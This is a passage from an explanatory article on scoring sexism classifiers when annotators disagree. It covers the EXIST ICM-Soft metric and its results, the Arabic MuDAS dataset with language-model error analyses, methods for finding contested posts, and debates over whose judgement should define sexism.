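For example, a forecast of 0.83 is higher than the actual share, so the union equals the forecast, and the score is 2 × 2.87 + 2 × 1.90 − 3 × 2.87 = 0.93. A forecast loses half of the available score if it is one vote too high and three quarters if it is one vote too low.

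The full score for the yes-or-no question adds the same calculation for "not sexist". For labels in a hierarchy, addition alone would count some information twice, because "direct" and "judgemental" both imply "sexist". The formula therefore subtracts the information content of the closest category that contains both labels, at the lower of their two shares.

Suppose each post has a single label, and 45% of all posts are sexist, 25% are direct and 10% are judgemental. Labelling a direct post correctly scores 2 bits. Labelling it "judgemental" scores −1.9, and labelling it "not sexist" scores −2.9. The penalty is smaller for "judgemental" because that label still correctly identifies the post as sexist.

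Vote shares from panels of six don't follow the normal curve that ICM-Soft assumes, because they take only seven values and many posts get unanimous votes. With the mean and standard deviation above, the curve implies that about 16% of panels are unanimous in either direction, but the figure was 35% (366 of 1,038) on the EXIST development tweets. ICM-Soft therefore treats unanimous posts as rarer than they are and gives them too much weight.

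ICM-Soft is not a proper score either. For the earlier post that 90% of people would call sexist, with the same curve and both labels included, predicting 1.0 scores 2.70 bits on average, while the honest forecast of 0.9 scores 2.26. A developer who wants a high rank therefore has reason to exaggerate on posts that look clear-cut. This may help explain how Nowakowski and colleagues won in 2025 after rounding their forecasts to the nearest sixth, which turns 0.95 into 1. However, a similar adjustment lowered one team's ICM-Soft in 2023.

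### What a score of 0.67 means

Raw ICM-Soft scores have no fixed range, because the information content depends on the votes in each test set. A perfect forecast earns an average of 3.12 bits per tweet on the yes-or-no question and 6.21 on intention. Since 2024, EXIST has rescaled the scores so that a perfect forecast gets 1 and a system that gives no answer gets 0:

normalised score = (ICM-Soft + IC(g)) / (2 × IC(g))

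Here IC(g) is the average over the test set, and normalised scores below 0 count as 0. The best system for tweets in 2025 had a raw score of 1.06, so its normalised score was (1.06 + 3.12) / 6.24 = 0.67. Because a raw score of zero normalises to 0.5, the system scored only about a third of the bits available to a perfect forecast. The 0.67 is not the share of tweets or votes that it predicted correctly.

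The best forecast of the votes scores 0.67. On the same test tweets, calling every tweet "not sexist" gets 0.12, and predicting 0.5 for every tweet would get between 0.35 and 0.4, judging by how the development panels voted and the illustrative curve above. Predicting the correct majority label for every tweet with complete certainty gets 0.69, slightly more than the best forecast, even though it ignores the disagreement. Choosing the wrong side on a clear post loses so many bits that a system has to find the majority before its estimates of the split can help much.

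The 2023 edition used a different lower limit, the score for giving every post the rarest label. This made little difference on the yes-or-no question, but on intention that baseline scored −33 bits, which pushed every other system close to the top of the scale. The best 2023 system on intention had a raw score of −1.3443 and a published normalised score of 0.81, while a 2025 run with a raw score of −1.3444 on the same test tweets got a normalised score of 0.39.

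### EXIST results from 2023 to 2026

The table puts the best known results on the scale used since 2024. The figures for memes in 2024 and videos in 2026 come from the leaderboards of EXIST (2024) and EXIST (2026).

| Task | Year | Best raw ICM-Soft | Perfect forecast | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, sexist or not | 2023 | 0.90 | 3.12 | 0.64 |
| Tweets, sexist or not | 2025 | 1.06 | 3.12 | 0.67 |
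| Tweets, intention | 2023 | −1.34 | 6.21 | 0.39 |
| Tweets, intention | 2025 | −0.44 | 6.21 | 0.46 |
| Memes, type of sexism | 2024 | −4.79 | 9.43 | 0.25 |
| Memes, type of sexism | 2026 | −2.89 | 9.43 | 0.35 |
| Videos, sexist or not | 2026 | 0.54 | 2.85 | 0.59 |

Systems gained less than three points in two years on the yes-or-no question for tweets. They improved more on intention and on the type of sexism in memes, where they started from much lower scores. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* reports a fourth-place score of 0.54 on the yes-or-no question for memes. The score for videos isn't directly comparable with the others, because most videos had only two votes. The vote shares for the test videos have an average entropy of 0.20 bits, which implies that annotators were split on only about a fifth of them.

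In 2023, Plaza and colleagues also tested how well single labels predict the votes. They gave each submitted label a probability of 1 and scored it against the vote shares. The best single-label run scored 57.3%, compared with 64.2% for the best run that submitted probabilities. These runs came from different teams, so the seven-point gap partly reflects differences between their models. The team with the best single-label run, Mario, scored 57.3% with the labels from its third run and 60.3% with the probabilities. If both came from the same model, keeping the probabilities raised its score by three points.

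Mario took the first three places in the hard evaluation but only 14th to 16th in the soft one. Its cross-entropy was about 1.9 bits, nearly twice that of a constant forecast of 0.5. The model was good at predicting the majority label but assigned it far too high a probability. The run that won the soft evaluation came 11th in the hard one.

Similar reversals occurred later. The winner of the 2025 soft evaluation for tweets came 16th in the hard evaluation. In 2026, the AI Wizards team ranked first at identifying the type of sexism in memes when scored against vote shares, but eighth when scored against single labels. On the yes-or-no question, it ranked fourth and 14th respectively. The hard rankings usually have more entrants, which explains part of the drop. AI Wizards also didn't tune the threshold at which a probability becomes a label.

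Single labels made up 67% of the runs across all tasks in 2025. According to EXIST, the share fell to 60% in 2026.

The choice of soft score also affects the ranking. Among the 58 runs for the yes-or-no question on videos in 2026, the top run by ICM-Soft had a cross-entropy of 1.23 bits, worse than forecasting 0.5 for every video. The run with the lowest cross-entropy, 0.75 bits, ranked 18th by ICM-Soft. Cautious forecasts do badly on ICM-Soft because most of these videos had unanimous votes, and a forecast of 0.8 for a unanimous post scores far lower than a forecast of 1. Cross-entropy penalizes such caution only slightly, but it heavily penalizes forecasts that are certain and wrong. Someone who wants to use the probabilities, for example to estimate how many viewers would object to a video, should probably prefer the 18th-ranked run.

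### Heart rate, brain activity and gaze

EXIST 2026 added recordings of people's bodily reactions to the memes and videos. The organisers hoped these would capture unconscious responses that labels miss. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze 200 times a second, a smartwatch that measured heart rate, or a headset with 16 electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Before the first session, they rested for two minutes to provide a baseline and answered questions about their background, social media use and style of thinking. They also rated their mood before each session. A session lasted about 45 minutes and covered 100 to 170 items, with a three-second pause after each.

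*Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* describes recordings of people viewing the 3,984 training memes. Sixteen people in their 20s and 30s took part, eight in an experiment with eye tracking and eight in one with EEG, and both experiments measured heart rate. At least two people viewed each meme. Six other people had labelled each meme for an earlier edition, and the researchers matched each recording with the majority label from those six. The data can therefore show whether viewers react differently to memes that other people labelled sexist, but not whether they react differently to memes they find sexist themselves.

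| Majority label | Average viewing time | Average number of fixations |
|---|---|---|
| Not sexist | 13.7 s | 40 |
| Direct | 15.8 s | 44 |
| Judgemental | 17.6 s | 50 |

A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one point. The researchers interpret the increase as greater mental effort, though memes that criticise sexism may simply contain more text. The groups overlap heavily, since viewing times within each had a standard deviation of 9 to 12 seconds.

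A model that combined the recordings with the text and image reached an ROC AUC of 0.794, which the researchers report as a significant 3.4% improvement over the same kind of model without them. The largest gain, 26.3% in F1, was for misogyny and non-sexual violence. The researchers counted only 51 training memes in that category, so a few memes could account for much of the gain. All these scores use majority labels, so they don't show whether the recordings help to predict how a panel will split.

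The AI Wizards team looked for a link between EEG and the labels before deciding whether to use the recordings. They found none for the yes-or-no question (p = 0.60). The link with intention was statistically significant but explained only about half a percent of the variation. A classifier in the earlier paper reached an AUC of 0.717 using EEG alone, which seems to conflict with these results, but the team tested only linear relationships, and a classifier can use more complicated ones.

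Another reason may be the team's data. The team tested 15,477 sessions, but the earlier paper reports 15,496 recordings, of which only 7,714 included EEG. Unless the organisers released more recordings, about half of the tested sessions may have had no real EEG data, which would have hidden a weak signal.

The AI Wizards team left out the sensor recordings and still won one of the three meme tasks. Chaviaras and colleagues included the recordings and got 0.43 on the yes-or-no question for memes, but they didn't test the same system without them. So far, no published result from the 2026 competition shows that the recordings improve forecasts of the votes. A platform would also have to show each new post to people wearing sensors before it could use recordings for that post.

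### Other competitions that score disagreement

EXIST took its separate hard and soft evaluations from Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions that began at SemEval in 2021. The series covers many kinds of disagreement, while GermEval 2024, the German-language competition with data from OFAI, is about sexism in comments on an Austrian newspaper's website.

| Competition | Material | Score for the spread of votes |
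|---|---|---|
| Learning with Disagreements 2021 | Several language tasks and image labelling | Cross-entropy |
| Learning with Disagreements 2023 | Hate speech, abuse, offensive language and misogyny | Cross-entropy |
| GermEval 2024 | Sexism in German comments | Jensen–Shannon distance |
| Learning with Disagreements 2025 | Irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference | Manhattan or Wasserstein distance |

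The 2021 edition mixed tasks where disagreement often comes from mistakes or ambiguity, such as naming the object in a picture, with more subjective ones, such as judging which text is funnier. The 2023 edition used only subjective tasks, and its data included the offensive tweets collected by Leonardelli and colleagues and the Arabic misogyny dataset ArMIS. Both editions also reported F1 against single labels.

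GermEval had one part for single labels and one for distributions. In the second, systems predicted the share of annotators who saw any sexism in a comment and the share who gave each grade from 0 to 4. Jensen–Shannon distance is a reasonable choice for the yes-or-no shares, but it ignores the order of the grades. If every annotator gives a comment a 0, a system that predicts only 1s gets the same score as one that predicts only 4s.

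Wasserstein distance, which the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements used for ordered scales, corrects this. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the forecast into the actual distribution. The forecast of 1s would have a distance of 1, and the forecast of 4s a distance of 4. The 2025 edition also had a separate task in which systems predicted each annotator's answer.

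### Scoring each group separately

A system can match the overall distribution perfectly and still be wrong about every group. If a tweet's votes split 3–3 along gender lines, a forecast of 0.5 gets a perfect score, although it is off by 0.5 for each group. The average score also doesn't reveal whether a system repeatedly leans towards the men's view on one topic and the women's view on another.

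Cross-entropy is easy to calculate separately for women's and men's votes. Because every EXIST panel has three women and three men, the cross-entropy for the whole panel is exactly the average of the two groups' scores. For example, if all the women and one of the men called a tweet sexist, a forecast of 0.67 has a cross-entropy of 0.58 for the women and 1.25 for the men, which average to the 0.92 shown for a 4–2 split in the first table. The organisers could publish both scores for every run without collecting any new votes.

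A higher number for men might mean only that their votes are more divided, and so harder to predict, rather than that the system favours women. A second figure, the average of the forecast minus the group's vote share, separates the two explanations. If a system predicts 0.5 for jokes that 70% of women and 40% of men call sexist, its average error is −0.2 for women and +0.1 for men, so it underestimates women's objections by more than it overestimates men's. Calculating this figure for each topic as well as for the whole test set would reveal errors that cancel out across topics.

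Systems that predict women's and men's votes separately should also be tested with the two forecasts swapped. If the forecast for women predicts men's votes as well as the forecast for men does, the system has learned nothing useful about gender.

Small samples of annotators limit the differences these scores can detect. The test tweets had 227 annotators, about 114 of each gender. If these annotators vary in strictness as much as those who labelled the English training tweets, the average errors for women and men would have to differ by more than about four percentage points to stand out from chance.

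The uncertainty is much greater for countries. The 227 annotators came from 28 countries, an average of eight per country, so the average error for a typical country would be uncertain by about 11 points in either direction. Residents of different countries also mostly read different tweets, so a country could score poorly just because its residents happened to receive difficult ones.

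## Model errors on posts that divide annotators

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Alaa Bazaid and Arkaitz Zubiaga trained the same models on majority, soft and per-annotator labels, then scored them separately on contested and unanimous comments.

### The MuDAS comments

Their dataset, MuDAS (Multi-Dialect Arabic Sexism), contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. They collected 77,603 comments from 68 videos on subjects such as divorce, women's work and the hijab. A small language model classified 17% of these as sexist. They oversampled those comments, which made up 42% of the sample chosen for annotation. The rates of sexism and disagreement in MuDAS therefore don't represent YouTube as a whole.

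Three native speakers, two men and one woman, labelled every comment in their dialect. All nine annotators were aged 20 to 31, and each was born in the country in question, still lived there and was a citizen. The guidelines covered benevolent sexism and, unlike EXIST's, classed a woman's account of mistreatment or a criticism of discrimination as "not sexist".

| Votes for "sexist" | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | All |
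|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 41.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 19.5% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 16.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 18.3% | 14.5% | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| 3 of 3 | 24.4% | 20.1% | 28.0% | 24.3% |
| Comments | 2,257 | 2,149 | 2,325 | 6,731 |

The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.532, compared with 0.37 for the EXIST tweets. On 450 hidden test items with clear answers, each annotator was right at least 95% of the time.

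The researchers also repeated 96 comments in later batches. Annotators changed their answer 6.6% of the time, while two members of the same panel disagreed on about 23% of comments. If the three panel members had held the same opinions and differed only because of this inconsistency, they would have split on about 10% of comments instead of 34%. Most of the disagreement in MuDAS therefore seems to reflect lasting differences between annotators, though they may have been consistent partly because they remembered some of their earlier answers.

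### Three kinds of label for the same comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on each kind of label. The per-annotator version had one head for each annotator. A panel of three can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so all three versions could learn from the same comments, unlike in EXIST.

The researchers also prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, with 24 labelled examples. They used one prompt to ask whether a comment was sexist and another to ask how many of the three annotators had said yes. The table shows results for 1,347 test comments from all three dialects. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist". A lower Manhattan distance is better.

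| Model | Labels or prompt | Macro F1 | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | Majority | 0.759 | 0.516 |
| MARBERT | Soft | 0.773 | 0.471 |
| MARBERT | Per-annotator | 0.770 | 0.449 |
| AraBERT | Majority | 0.771 | 0.476 |
| AraBERT | Soft | 0.776 | 0.453 |
| AraBERT | Per-annotator | 0.777 | 0.445 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes or no | 0.799 | 0.467 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Number of votes | 0.809 | 0.398 |

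The kind of label used in training barely affected F1. In all 16 comparisons with majority-label training, across two models and four test sets, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in F1 included zero. Manhattan distance usually fell, but the fall was statistically clear in only four of the 16 comparisons.

The overall change is small because larger changes on contested and unanimous comments partly offset each other. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments in seven of eight cases, and moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of eight. For AraBERT on the combined test set, the distance fell by 0.214 on contested comments and rose by 0.078 on unanimous ones. Making every prediction less extreme would produce the same pattern. For example, changing a prediction from 0.95 to 0.85 brings it closer to a 2–1 vote for "sexist" but further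 from a 3–0 vote.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports a similar comparison on English posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. BERT's accuracy fell from 80% on unanimous posts to 58% on contested ones, whether it was trained on majority or soft labels. With one head per annotator, accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. Some of those heads had as few as 50 training posts, which may explain why this version did worst on contested posts.

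### Error rates on contested comments

In MuDAS, GPT-5.6 Terra and the models trained on majority labels were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an annotator picked at random would also disagree with the majority label on a third of the contested comments.

Earlier language models showed the same pattern in English. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on the 10,753 tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected.

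| Vote on the tweet | Accuracy, six closed models | Accuracy, six open models |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 86% |
| 4–1 | 72% | 69% |
| 3–2 | 57% | 56% |

Always answering "not offensive" would have been right on 55% of the tweets that split annotators 3–2. The models tended to repeat their answers when asked again, even on tweets that had divided annotators. Fine-tuning one of the smaller models, Llama 3 8B, raised its accuracy on the 3–2 tweets in the test set from 54% to 64% at best.

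Newer models still make more errors on contested posts than on unanimous ones. On the combined MuDAS test set, GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on contested comments, almost the same gap as AraBERT's.

### Opposite errors behind similar scores

GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT had similar F1 scores, but their errors were very different. The AraBERT counts below are estimates from its published scores.

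| Model | Comments wrongly flagged | Sexist comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, yes-or-no prompt | 206 | 64 |
| AraBERT, majority labels | about 125 | about 155 |

Two comments illustrate the difference. An Egyptian commenter tells a woman (in translation) that "the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice". All three annotators and both fine-tuned models labeled this not sexist, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged it. A Saudi commenter writes that "the wife's duty is obedience and raising the children". Two of three annotators called this sexist, as did GPT-5.6 Terra, but both fine-tuned models missed it. Every model would have a macro F1 of 0.33 on these two comments, even though a moderator using GPT-5.6 Terra would remove both and one using either fine-tuned model would keep both.

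Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted the errors by type. The table covers non-sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged but both fine-tuned models did not, and sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught but both fine-tuned models missed.

| Error | Kind of comment | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-5.6 Terra | Religious or modesty advice | 35 |
| | Neutral debate about roles, money or law | 22 |
| | Attack on one specific woman | 12 |
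| | Other | 20 |
| Missed by the fine-tuned models | Generalisation within a longer comment | 21 |
| | Prescriptive or benevolent gender roles | 20 |
| | Victim-blaming | 9 |
| | Sarcasm, metaphor or insult to one woman | 9 |
| | Other | 14 |

Many of these errors were on comments on which the annotators agreed. All three had chosen "not sexist" for 23 of the 35 pieces of religious advice, and "sexist" for 35 of the 73 comments that the fine-tuned models missed. One person sorted all the errors. Because the sorting covered only errors, the counts don't show what share of religious advice GPT-5.6 Terra flags.

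The fine-tuned models were trained on about 1,500 comments per dialect, perhaps too few to recognise sexism that doesn't use insulting words. But they had an advantage over GPT-5.6 Terra, because comments from the same video could appear in both the training and the test data.

### Why language models flag too much

Some of the over-flagging comes from the definition of sexism in the prompt. When Bazaid and Zubiaga replaced the annotators' definition with one that covered sexism against anyone, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 238 comments, up from 206. Many of the extra errors were comments criticizing men.

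The prompt also left out the guidelines' examples of comments that mention women without being sexist, such as criticism of one woman for reasons unrelated to her gender. Adding them might prevent some of the 12 errors on posts about specific women. It would probably help less with religious advice, which the published examples don't cover. The annotators apparently decided for themselves when such advice was sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra labeled it differently. The data can't show whether the model is biased against religious content or interprets the definition more strictly.

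Training a model mainly for Arabic doesn't prevent false positives. Four smaller Arabic-centric models flagged 27–52% of the comments that all three annotators considered not sexist, compared with 18–23% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Other studies mostly find errors in the same direction. On tweets that annotators labelled "not offensive" by 3 votes to 2, the models tested by Lu and colleagues were right only 46% of the time. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (Dutta and Banducci, 2025) found that five language models frequently classified British political tweets *opposing* sexism as harmful. Similar errors occur with other kinds of classifiers and on posts about other groups. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that the toxicity classifier Perspective wrongly flagged 508 harmless texts about gay people and correctly flagged 87 hateful ones.

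*Beyond Binary Moderation* (2025) found the opposite with comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only six comments but missed 103 of 440, often because the sexism was subtle or depended on context. Whether a model flags too much or too little therefore varies with the model, prompt and material, so a platform would need to test this on its own posts.

### Limits of nine annotators

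Most models did worst on Egyptian comments. One can compare this with human disagreement by calculating how often two annotators agreed on the test comments and how often the models agreed with an annotator.

| Dialect | Two annotators | AraBERT and an annotator | GPT-5.6 Terra and an annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Egyptian | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| Moroccan | 78% | 76% | 80% |

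GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the Moroccan annotators slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but its agreement with the Egyptian annotators was 11 points lower than their agreement with each other. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither the proportion of contested comments nor the strength of the dialect explained most of the lower Egyptian scores. The models may be worse at Egyptian Arabic, the Egyptian comments may be harder to classify, or the three Egyptian annotators may have an unusually narrow idea of sexism.

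Each panel judged only comments in its own dialect, so MuDAS can't separate these explanations or show whether Egyptians and Moroccans disagree about sexism. Three people in their twenties or early thirties can't represent a country. With only one woman on each panel, a difference between her and the men could be purely personal. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to ask each panel to label some comments in the other two dialects, and to have new Egyptian annotators relabel a random sample.

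### Finding contested posts

A platform could send contested posts to human moderators if a model could identify them. To test whether models can do this, Bazaid and Zubiaga ranked comments by how close each model's prediction was to an even split, and scored the rankings with ROC AUC. The baseline was a classifier that used only word counts.

| Model | ROC AUC across test sets |
|---|---|
| Word-count baseline | 0.586–0.600 |
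| Fine-tuned, majority labels | 0.580–0.652 |
| Fine-tuned, soft labels | 0.604–0.664 |
| Fine-tuned, per-annotator labels | 0.608–0.672 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, number of votes | 0.537–0.620 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, imitating each annotator | 0.536–0.608 |

The best result, 0.672, was for Saudi comments, of which 34% were contested. Suppose a platform reviewed the 20% of these comments that the model was least sure about. If the scores follow normal curves, about 55% of the reviewed comments would be contested, compared with 44% using word counts and 34% using a random sample. About two thirds of the contested comments would still go unreviewed.

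These models could hardly predict which comments divide the annotators, but better results may be possible. The same three people labelled every comment in a dialect and usually gave the same answer when asked again, so the set of comments that divides them is fairly stable. The small lead over word counts fits an earlier finding by Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini, in *Is a bunch of words enough to detect disagreement in hateful content?*, that a few elements of a text can indicate whether people will disagree about it.

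Two studies from October 2026 report somewhat better detection in English. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The copies judged 1,000 items from a hate speech dataset and explained their decisions. The evenness of their split predicted which items had divided human annotators most, with an AUC of 0.66. Adding the similarity of their explanations raised the AUC to 0.72. A single copy's stated confidence reached only 0.61.

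Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments. The model's confidence in its answer about toxicity was useless for finding contested comments (AUC 0.46, where 0.5 is chance). Yadav also asked the model separately whether each comment was a threat, an insult, obscene and so on, and its uncertainty about those answers gave an AUC of 0.75. This method failed on a sample from the dataset that Wawer and Chudziak used, with an AUC of 0.52. Yadav attributes the failure to questions designed for toxicity rather than hate speech, so a version for sexism would probably need its own questions.

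Changing the wording of a prompt can also help identify texts that annotators disagree on. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most of the models tested were more sensitive to prompt wording on texts that had divided people, but Mistral was less sensitive on those texts.

Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily help it predict how annotators will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with versions trained to reason through problems that have one correct answer. On the most contested texts, which included hate speech, the reasoning versions predicted the share of votes better in only 18% of comparisons. Asking a model directly what percentage of annotators would say yes nearly always worked better than asking it for a label ten times and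 counting the answers.

Even a reliable detector of contested posts would not always pick the best ones for human review. Yadav considers a platform for which leaving up a toxic comment costs 5 units, removing a harmless one costs 1 and a human review costs 0.5. If half of annotators call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as reviewing it. At these costs, review saves the most on comments that about a sixth of people would call toxic, because leaving them up and removing them have the same expected cost.

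## Whose judgement should decide what counts as sexist

Knowing how serious each kind of mistake is can help a platform choose which posts to review, but the platform must still decide whose judgement of a post to accept. Perspectivists want to keep every annotator's answer. Others give more weight to people who have experienced sexism, or want experts to write one definition and apply it to every post.

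Two posts show how these views differ. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) gives the first, "women need to be protected", as an example of benevolent sexism. Suppose that 40% of women and 20% of men call it sexist, or 30% of people overall. The second is the Egyptian comment that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, which all three local annotators called "not sexist" but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged.

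### Keeping every perspective

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue that people can label the same thing differently without any of them being wrong. Using the majority label hides this and treats the larger group's opinion as fact. People also disagree on questions that are not matters of taste. The paper cites a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, lower than the 0.37 for the EXIST tweets.

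In the weak version of perspectivism, researchers collect several opinions but may still reduce them to one label, while in the strong version they keep all the labels for training or testing.

One weak perspectivist method uses at least 12 annotators and discards any post without a statistically significant majority. At the usual 5% level, at least 10 of 12 annotators must agree. A panel of six would have to be unanimous, which happened for only 35% of the EXIST development tweets, and a panel of three could never reach significance. The method produces reliable labels, but it would usually discard the compliment, which is the kind of post strong perspectivists particularly want to keep.

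Under strong perspectivism, the compliment would get a soft label of about 0.3 and the hijab comment would get 0. These labels measure the annotators' opinions, not whether either post is sexist. They also depend on who is on the panel. Adding annotators from other countries might raise the hijab comment's label, and perspectivism alone provides no basis for deciding whether to include them.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) supports keeping annotator disagreement but similarly criticises perspectivist researchers for often not saying whose views they prioritise or which disagreements they consider acceptable. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits of acceptable disagreement are harder to set for hate speech, and researchers who don't state them still influence them by choosing the annotators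 and the question.

In a paper for a workshop on perspectivism (*Proceedings of NLPerspectives*, Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues, 2024), Mathieu Valette makes the more fundamental objection that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. An annotator may sincerely find the compliment harmless, but that doesn't make it harmless. Labels may also vary because annotators are tired or badly paid. Basile and colleagues likewise list the separation of opinion from error as an unsolved problem.

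Valette's objection matters more when researchers treat the share of votes as a measure of how sexist a post is than when they want to know how many people would object to it. For the second purpose, sincere opinions are what they need.

### Sexism as a social norm

Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that a post's sexism is separate from its offensiveness, because offence is a personal reaction while sexism depends on stereotypes that a society shares. Researchers can catalogue these stereotypes whether or not a particular reader believes them. On this view, the compliment is sexist because it presents women as weak, and the fact that 70% of people accept it shows only how common the stereotype is. Cercas Curry and colleagues add that people avoid calling a statement sexist if they agree with it, because they don't want to seem sexist.

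They also reject giving every vote equal weight. They draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people who have experienced a form of discrimination understand it best. If only a minority of annotators has that experience, their dissent should count for more. They cite a study in which white annotators were worse than Black annotators at recognising anti-Black racism. However, any such comparison needs a standard for what counts as racist, which is part of what people disagree about.

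The theory is harder to apply to the hijab comment. The comment gives women a duty because they are women, and Cercas Curry and colleagues quote a definition from the European Institute for Gender Equality that links sexism to beliefs about the roles women and men should play. But they also say that a statement's meaning depends on its culture, and that researchers should negotiate the boundaries of sexism with the communities concerned, which in this case include the Egyptian annotators.

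According to *What Majority Labels Hide*, the MuDAS annotators distinguished religious advice about women's dress from policing women's modesty, which they labelled sexist. But only one of the three Egyptian annotators was a woman. Even if 60% of Egyptian women found the hijab comment sexist, there would be a 40% chance that the one woman on the panel did not. Under standpoint theory, the panel's unanimous vote that the comment was not sexist is therefore weak evidence.

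Cercas Curry and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to recruit annotators who can recognise every instance of sexism, or even to know what characteristics such annotators would need. They recommend asking about sexism and offence separately and letting annotators say when they lack the experience to judge a post.

An experiment described by Fleisig and colleagues (2024) suggests that asking annotators separate questions would help. Some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code that banned outfits matching that description. The second group found violations less often than the first group found matches. Similarly, some annotators may recognise a stereotype in a compliment but answer "not sexist" because they don't want a platform to punish its author.

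### One written definition

A written policy lets a platform treat similar posts alike and gives users a rule they can read and challenge. Fleisig and colleagues note that a boundary set by averaging opinions is hard to locate or contest.

They describe a range of approaches from "democratic" to "expert-driven". For example, medical labels require medical training, while a community's norms should reflect the views of all its members. They count lived experience as a form of expertise, so the approach to labelling sexism could reasonably fall anywhere on this range. They recommend choosing a position openly instead of defaulting to a majority vote.

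Valette also favours more skilled annotation, in which better-paid people study whole texts in context instead of voting quickly on isolated samples. Context also matters in MuDAS, where GPT-5.6 Terra and both fine-tuned models all missed 14 sexist comments, six of which were sexist only in light of the video or the thread.

The EDOS definitions count compliments that belittle women as sexist, however many readers like them. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines also make annotators much more consistent. But people can consistently apply a definition that is wrong. Moderators following a policy that covered only hostile sexism, for example, would consistently leave such compliments up.

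For the hijab comment, the policy's author would have to decide whether a religious duty that applies to women counts as a sexist gender role. Adding a sentence on this to the MuDAS guidelines would probably make the model and the annotators agree more often, but whoever wrote the sentence would then be making the choice.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a system that estimates how people targeted by a comment would rate it. One language model identifies the groups the comment might harm. A second predicts each annotator's rating from the comment, the annotator's demographic traits and a short survey about their online experiences. The system then selects the predictions for annotators who belong to a targeted group.

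They used the same American toxicity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, as the jury model of Gordon and colleagues. The table shows average errors for members of the targeted groups. The baseline uses only the text and predicts the same rating for everyone.

| Prediction | Baseline | With traits and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The members' average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
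| Variance among the members' ratings | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| Ratings when members found the comment offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

These are clear improvements, but the system may partly have learned to recognise individuals. More than 91% of the combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to only one person. The researchers split the data by comment, and each person rated about 20 comments, so nearly everyone in the test data had probably also rated comments in the training data. Orlikowski and colleagues found that most of the benefit of demographic traits disappeared when they tested their model on new people.

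The system also has to identify the right group. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%.

Adding only the annotator's gender to the text raised a model's average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 1.0. One extra fact should not make predictions that much worse, and the models that instead added only LGBT status, social media use or opinions about technology had the same three published scores as the gender model. All four may therefore have failed to train properly, so the result is weak evidence that gender doesn't matter.

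None of these results is specific to sexism. In EXIST, women already cast half the votes and differ little from men on average, so predicting women's ratings would rarely reverse a label. The method could help more with posts about smaller groups, such as Muslim women, who may be missing from a panel. But small groups also provide little training data, and the average error for transgender annotators was above 1.24, compared with 0.69 for all annotators.

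### Differences within a group

Weighting votes by identity can hide disagreement within a group. In the compliment example, 60% of women accept the remark, so a majority vote among women would label it not sexist and discard the opinion of the other 40%. The verdict also depends on which women are asked, since a random panel of three would call the compliment sexist by majority vote 35% of the time.

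Giving women's votes double weight preserves more of their disagreement, but it raises the overall share who call the compliment sexist only from 30% to 33%.

Giving women's labels extra weight could even reduce the number of posts labelled sexist. In the pilot by Abercrombie and colleagues, women tended to label fewer comments sexist than men did (a correlation of −0.40, p = 0.08), and the later study by Jiang and colleagues found the same tendency. Neither result was statistically significant after any correction, so they don't show that women are more lenient in general, only that women's labels can't simply be used as a measure of sensitivity to sexism.

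Jiang and colleagues still recommend choosing annotators with relevant experience and expertise. They cite a study in which crowd workers with lower levels of benevolent sexism agreed more often with experts about misogyny. A researcher who values experience could ask about it directly. Fleisig and colleagues, for example, used a survey in 2023 to ask people whether they had been targets of toxic content.

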